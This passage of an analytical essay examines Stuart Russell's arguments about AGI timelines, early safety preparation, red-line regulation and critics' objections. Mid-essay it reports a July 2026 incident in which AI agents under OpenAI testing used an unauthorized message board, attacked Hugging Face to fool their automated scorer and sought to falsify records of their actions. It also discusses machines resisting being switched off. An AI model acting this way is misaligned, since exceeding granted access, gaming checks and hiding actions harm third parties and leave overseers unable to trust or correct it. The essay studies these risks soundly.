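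Cumulative discovery is harder to judge. Russell wrote in 2023 that nobody had even the beginning of an idea of how LLMs could manage a feat like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. AI has since produced major results in mathematics. In November 2026 it led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI had published a faster method for multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices, which takes about *n*^2.25 operations. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). These results show that AI can make new discoveries, but not that a system builds up concepts of its own from one problem to the next, which is what Russell asked for.

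LIGO also required people to design instruments, build them and separate a tiny signal from noise, and a mathematical proof involves none of this. The difference matters because companies train reasoning models with the "verified rewards" Gardels mentions, which reward a model when a check confirms its answer. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code quickly and cheaply, but the physicists behind LIGO had to wait until 2015 to learn whether their detectors worked. AI will therefore probably advance more slowly in sciences where the answer comes from a long experiment. The comparison with LIGO is still a little unfair to AI, since no single person could have built it either.

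The consistent world model is the piece we can say least about. Russell's evidence that ChatGPT lacked one was that it made things up and contradicted itself on simple facts. He called this evidence anecdotal because nobody understood how the system worked internally. Evidence from good performance is weak for the same reason. A long proof contains many statements that must all agree, so an AI system that finds one can keep its claims consistent in mathematics, where a checker catches its errors. It may do worse on questions about the world that no program can check. Russell also asked for a design that *necessarily* produces a consistent model, and no number of correct answers can show that a design does this.

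### How his view compares with other forecasts

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. This supports Russell's view that AI needs new ideas more than it needs bigger computers. But it also suggests that companies can find useful ideas quickly, though many may be small improvements rather than the conceptual breakthroughs he meant. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Russell's earlier point that faster hardware shortens experiments.

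Some industry forecasts have not moved closer. Hassabis said in 2023 that something like AGI might come within a decade, and the range on the podcast host's list, 2030 to 2035, is about the same. In June 2026, Hassabis said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity," meaning the start of a period of extremely rapid change driven by AI.

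The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to Russell's definition of AGI, and the forecast puts it much sooner than he suggested when he said AGI would take longer than the executives predicted.

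The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading companies. Russell's case for a longer wait is that people find it hard to come up with new ideas. On the podcast he also illustrated the intelligence explosion with a system that has, loosely speaking, an IQ of 150 and designs one with 170, which designs one with 250. If AI systems can find the missing breakthroughs themselves, the pace of human discovery since 1956 is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

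## Why does Russell want action before the date is known?

Russell's case for preparing now does not require any of these forecasts to be right. It is an argument about what to do when nobody knows the date, and it has four premises:

1. If people lose control of machines more capable than themselves, they may never regain it.
2. Nobody knows when such machines will exist, and they could come soon.
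3. Nobody knows how long it will take to solve the problem of control.
4. Preparing too early costs much less than preparing too late.

In his July 2023 testimony, Russell said he would rather people "prepare now and then find we have plenty of time to spare" than start too late and find "our species at a dead end." He repeated this comparison in the December statement.

In his 2019 book, Russell gives the example of astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He writes that people would not wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. They would start a worldwide emergency project at once, because they could not say in advance how much time it needed. When to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the harm would come.

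The example supports the third premise better than the second. Astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and when, whereas AGI has no known date and might do no harm. A closer comparison would be an asteroid that could arrive in any year from now on. That would be a stronger reason to start early, if the chance of a collision was realistic.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what counts as preparing. Safety research costs little by the standards of the AI industry. In 2023, foundations and private individuals paid for most of it, and the US National Science Foundation had only recently created a small program to fund it. Keeping companies from releasing their products would cost far more.

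### What a ten-year delay does to the odds

The earlier model of missing breakthroughs can also show the effect of starting late. Suppose safety work takes 20 years, and AGI is dangerous if it arrives before the work is finished. If people start today, they are exposed to that danger for 20 years, and waiting ten years to start would extend this to 30.

| What is missing | Chance that AGI comes first if work starts now | If work starts in ten years |
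|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, average wait 80 years | 22% | 31% |
| Four in sequence, 20 years each | 2% | 7% |

The ten-year delay adds about nine percentage points to the risk if one breakthrough is missing and about five if four are. With four missing, the risk is still small, but it has more than tripled. Russell's "breathing space" comes from the low chance of an early arrival, and waiting ten years uses up a good part of it.

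By these figures, starting now is the better choice if AGI arriving without a solution would be more than about 11 times as bad as the cost of starting ten years earlier, or about 21 times as bad if four breakthroughs are missing. Few people would think permanently losing control is only 21 times as bad as paying for ten years of research.

The model assumes that the work succeeds and takes 20 years no matter when it starts. Robin Hanson's objection, that people will know much more about advanced AI later, is a reason to doubt that the length is fixed. If waiting ten years cut the work to ten years, it would end on the same date and the delay would add no risk. But some of what people learn in those ten years would probably come from early safety work.

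### Money and competition

Russell expects waiting to make the problem harder, partly because of the money at stake. He told the Senate that AGI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, increasing world output roughly tenfold. He put the present value of that increase at about 14 quadrillion dollars and called the huge investments in AI a rounding error in comparison. He likened the prize to a magnet that pulls harder as people get closer to it.

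Russell estimates a year's spending on AGI at a trillion dollars. By a rough calculation, an investor who could keep the whole prize would break even on that spending with a one in 14,000 chance of success. No company could keep the whole prize, but one that expected to keep 1 percent would break even at one in 140. Each breakthrough improves the odds and so justifies more spending, which pays for research on the next breakthrough.

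Competition adds to the pressure. In the spring of 2026 Russell was an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company's leaders of breaking their promise to keep it a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers hired him at $5,000 an hour. He testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was threatening humanity, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported on May 8. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* adds that he expected the first company to develop AGI to have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. A company that believes this has little reason to stop alone, because it would give up its chance at that advantage and its rivals would keep going, so the danger would hardly fall.

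According to Russell, company leaders feel trapped in a race. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* describes his pre-trial testimony of December 2, 2025, in which he said that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed concern about a race "they couldn't pull out of." Bove reported that Russell said in New Delhi in February that the heads of the main AI companies wanted to "disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally," because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

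This is Russell's account of what the leaders think, and they have an interest in saying they have no choice. He was also a paid witness for one side in the trial, though he had said much the same in February. The judge had told the lawyers that AI's safety risks were not on trial, so the jury did not have to decide whether he was right. If he is, only a rule that binds every company would help, which explains why he addresses governments. He also told the Senate that open-source language models, which anyone can copy and run, would make such rules harder to enforce as the models spread.

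### Rules that need no date

Russell's proposals don't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive, unlike a law designed to take effect ten years beforehand. They depend on what a system does and what its developer can show. His basic principle is that developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power plants must. If a developer could not meet this requirement, he told the Senate, "so be it." The rule would be the same whether AGI was two years away or fifty.

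Since "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell starts with red lines, specific behaviors that an AI system must never show. His examples include copying itself, breaking into other computer systems, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Developers would have to prove in advance that a system would not do these things. If it did, they would have to shut it down and take it off the market immediately, and they might also pay a fine. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. Russell says a system could respect all the red lines and still do harm.

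In the December 2025 testimony he also suggested that, for humanity to accept an AI system, its risk of causing extinction would have to be closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the risk from asteroids. Leading experts had given estimates of around 25 percent, though he did not know how they had arrived at them. (His own 25 percent estimate, about the investment bubble, is unrelated.) The gap is so wide that timing hardly matters. Even if a 25 percent risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.29 percent a year, or roughly 290,000 times the level he suggested.

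Testing alone could not show that a system met this limit. Even if nothing ever went wrong, testers would need about 300 million years of operation, added up over all the copies, to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was low enough. The evidence would have to be a proof based on how the system is designed to work. In 2023 Russell said that nobody had the technical understanding for this, and he called existing safety methods "highly porous." His rule could therefore keep the most capable systems off the market until researchers can produce such proofs. The rule does not need a date for AGI, but the length of the delay would depend on when such proofs become possible, which is just as hard to predict.

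### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents crossed one of Russell's red lines. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software weaknesses and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A report for the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

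Russell had proposed banning this behavior three years earlier, without predicting when it would appear. The agents probably fell well short of his demanding definition of AGI, so a law that applied only to AGI would not have covered them.

He wanted developers to take such systems off the market. That remedy fits this case less well, because a rule that takes effect at release does not cover damage that a model does during testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the METR report, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

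OpenAI quarantined the internal model and delayed some of its most advanced training, so it was able to slow down at least briefly despite the race. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model.

The incident raises two practical problems for red lines. A developer has to notice a violation before it can shut a system down, and OpenAI's alarm came on July 19, eight days after the attack began. Regulators would also have to distinguish authorized from unauthorized hacking, because these agents' assigned task was to break into a test target.

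Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, did not think the agents had run amok. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had got what it asked for, by cheating. This is only partly reassuring, because the King Midas problem is also about machines that do what people ask in ways nobody wanted.

### Objections to acting now

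The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell responds with his asteroid analogy. He also rejects Ng's comparison because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

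The asteroid reply depends on a timeline. If AGI were certain to be 500 years away and the control problem took 20 years to solve, people could safely wait. Waiting would be harder to justify if 500 years were only the average, because a single missing breakthrough would still have a 4 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If four breakthroughs had to come in sequence, each taking 125 years on average, the chance of all four arriving in that time would be only about 1 in 40,000. Ng's objection is therefore strong for someone who is confident that several very hard steps remain. The reply about the Mars plan depends less on a date, because work on building AGI has already begun.

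Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, so engineers can make AI safe through the choices they make as they develop it. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker similarly expected the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to eliminate the serious risks. Russell's replies to them don't depend on when AGI arrives. He tells LeCun that a machine with almost any goal will avoid being switched off, as the coffee robot does. He tells Pinker that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and preventing them, and that it did not prevent Chernobyl or Fukushima.

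The July break-in offers some support to both sides. Nobody told the agents to hide their cheating, but they looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they believed the scorer would check those records. But OpenAI found that its training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, which may have contributed to the attack, and engineers can try to correct that training. Learning from failures works as long as people can recover from each one and fix its cause before a more capable system arrives. Whether they will have enough time depends on how fast AI advances.

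Michael Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, dismissed superintelligence as a science-fiction term in an October 2026 interview with the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). He didn't mind people discussing it on the side, but thought that making it the dominant topic was very harmful to technological development and to young people. He blamed the break-in mainly on bad engineering and said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

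Russell had already answered part of this in 2019, when he asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. His reply doesn't depend on a timeline, but it shows only that superintelligence may be possible. Jordan could accept it and still consider the subject too remote to dominate public debate, and Russell would have to argue about timing again to answer him.

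The charge of distraction is easier to answer, because many of Russell's proposals deal with existing harms. For example, he asked the Senate for labels on machine-generated content and a right for people to know whether they are talking to a machine. His demand for proof before release also partly resembles the discipline Jordan admires in chemical engineering. Jordan and Russell differ more over the companies' motives. Jordan considers the industry's calls for regulation "theater," whereas Russell thinks its leaders would stop if they could.

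Acting early could also delay the benefits of AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions often leave out how AI could prevent medical errors and car accidents. Russell's reply, which also doesn't depend on a timeline, is that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks. He gives the example of nuclear power, which added about a tenth as much net capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster.

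But delay is expensive if Russell's own estimate of AI's value, 14 quadrillion dollars, is right. At a discount rate of 5 percent, receiving that sum a year later lowers its present value by about 670 trillion dollars, several times the world's annual output. The premise that preparing early costs little is therefore plausible for research that continues alongside AI development, but not for a rule that delays a system that would have been safe.

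Such a delay can still be worth it. If a bad outcome is worth nothing, a one-year delay pays for itself when it raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 84 percent. A ten-year delay would have to raise it from 50 to about 81 percent. This calculation covers only money. It leaves out the lives a catastrophe would end and the lives better medicine could have saved during the delay. Someone could therefore accept Russell's argument for starting safety research now and still oppose a long ban on releasing advanced AI.
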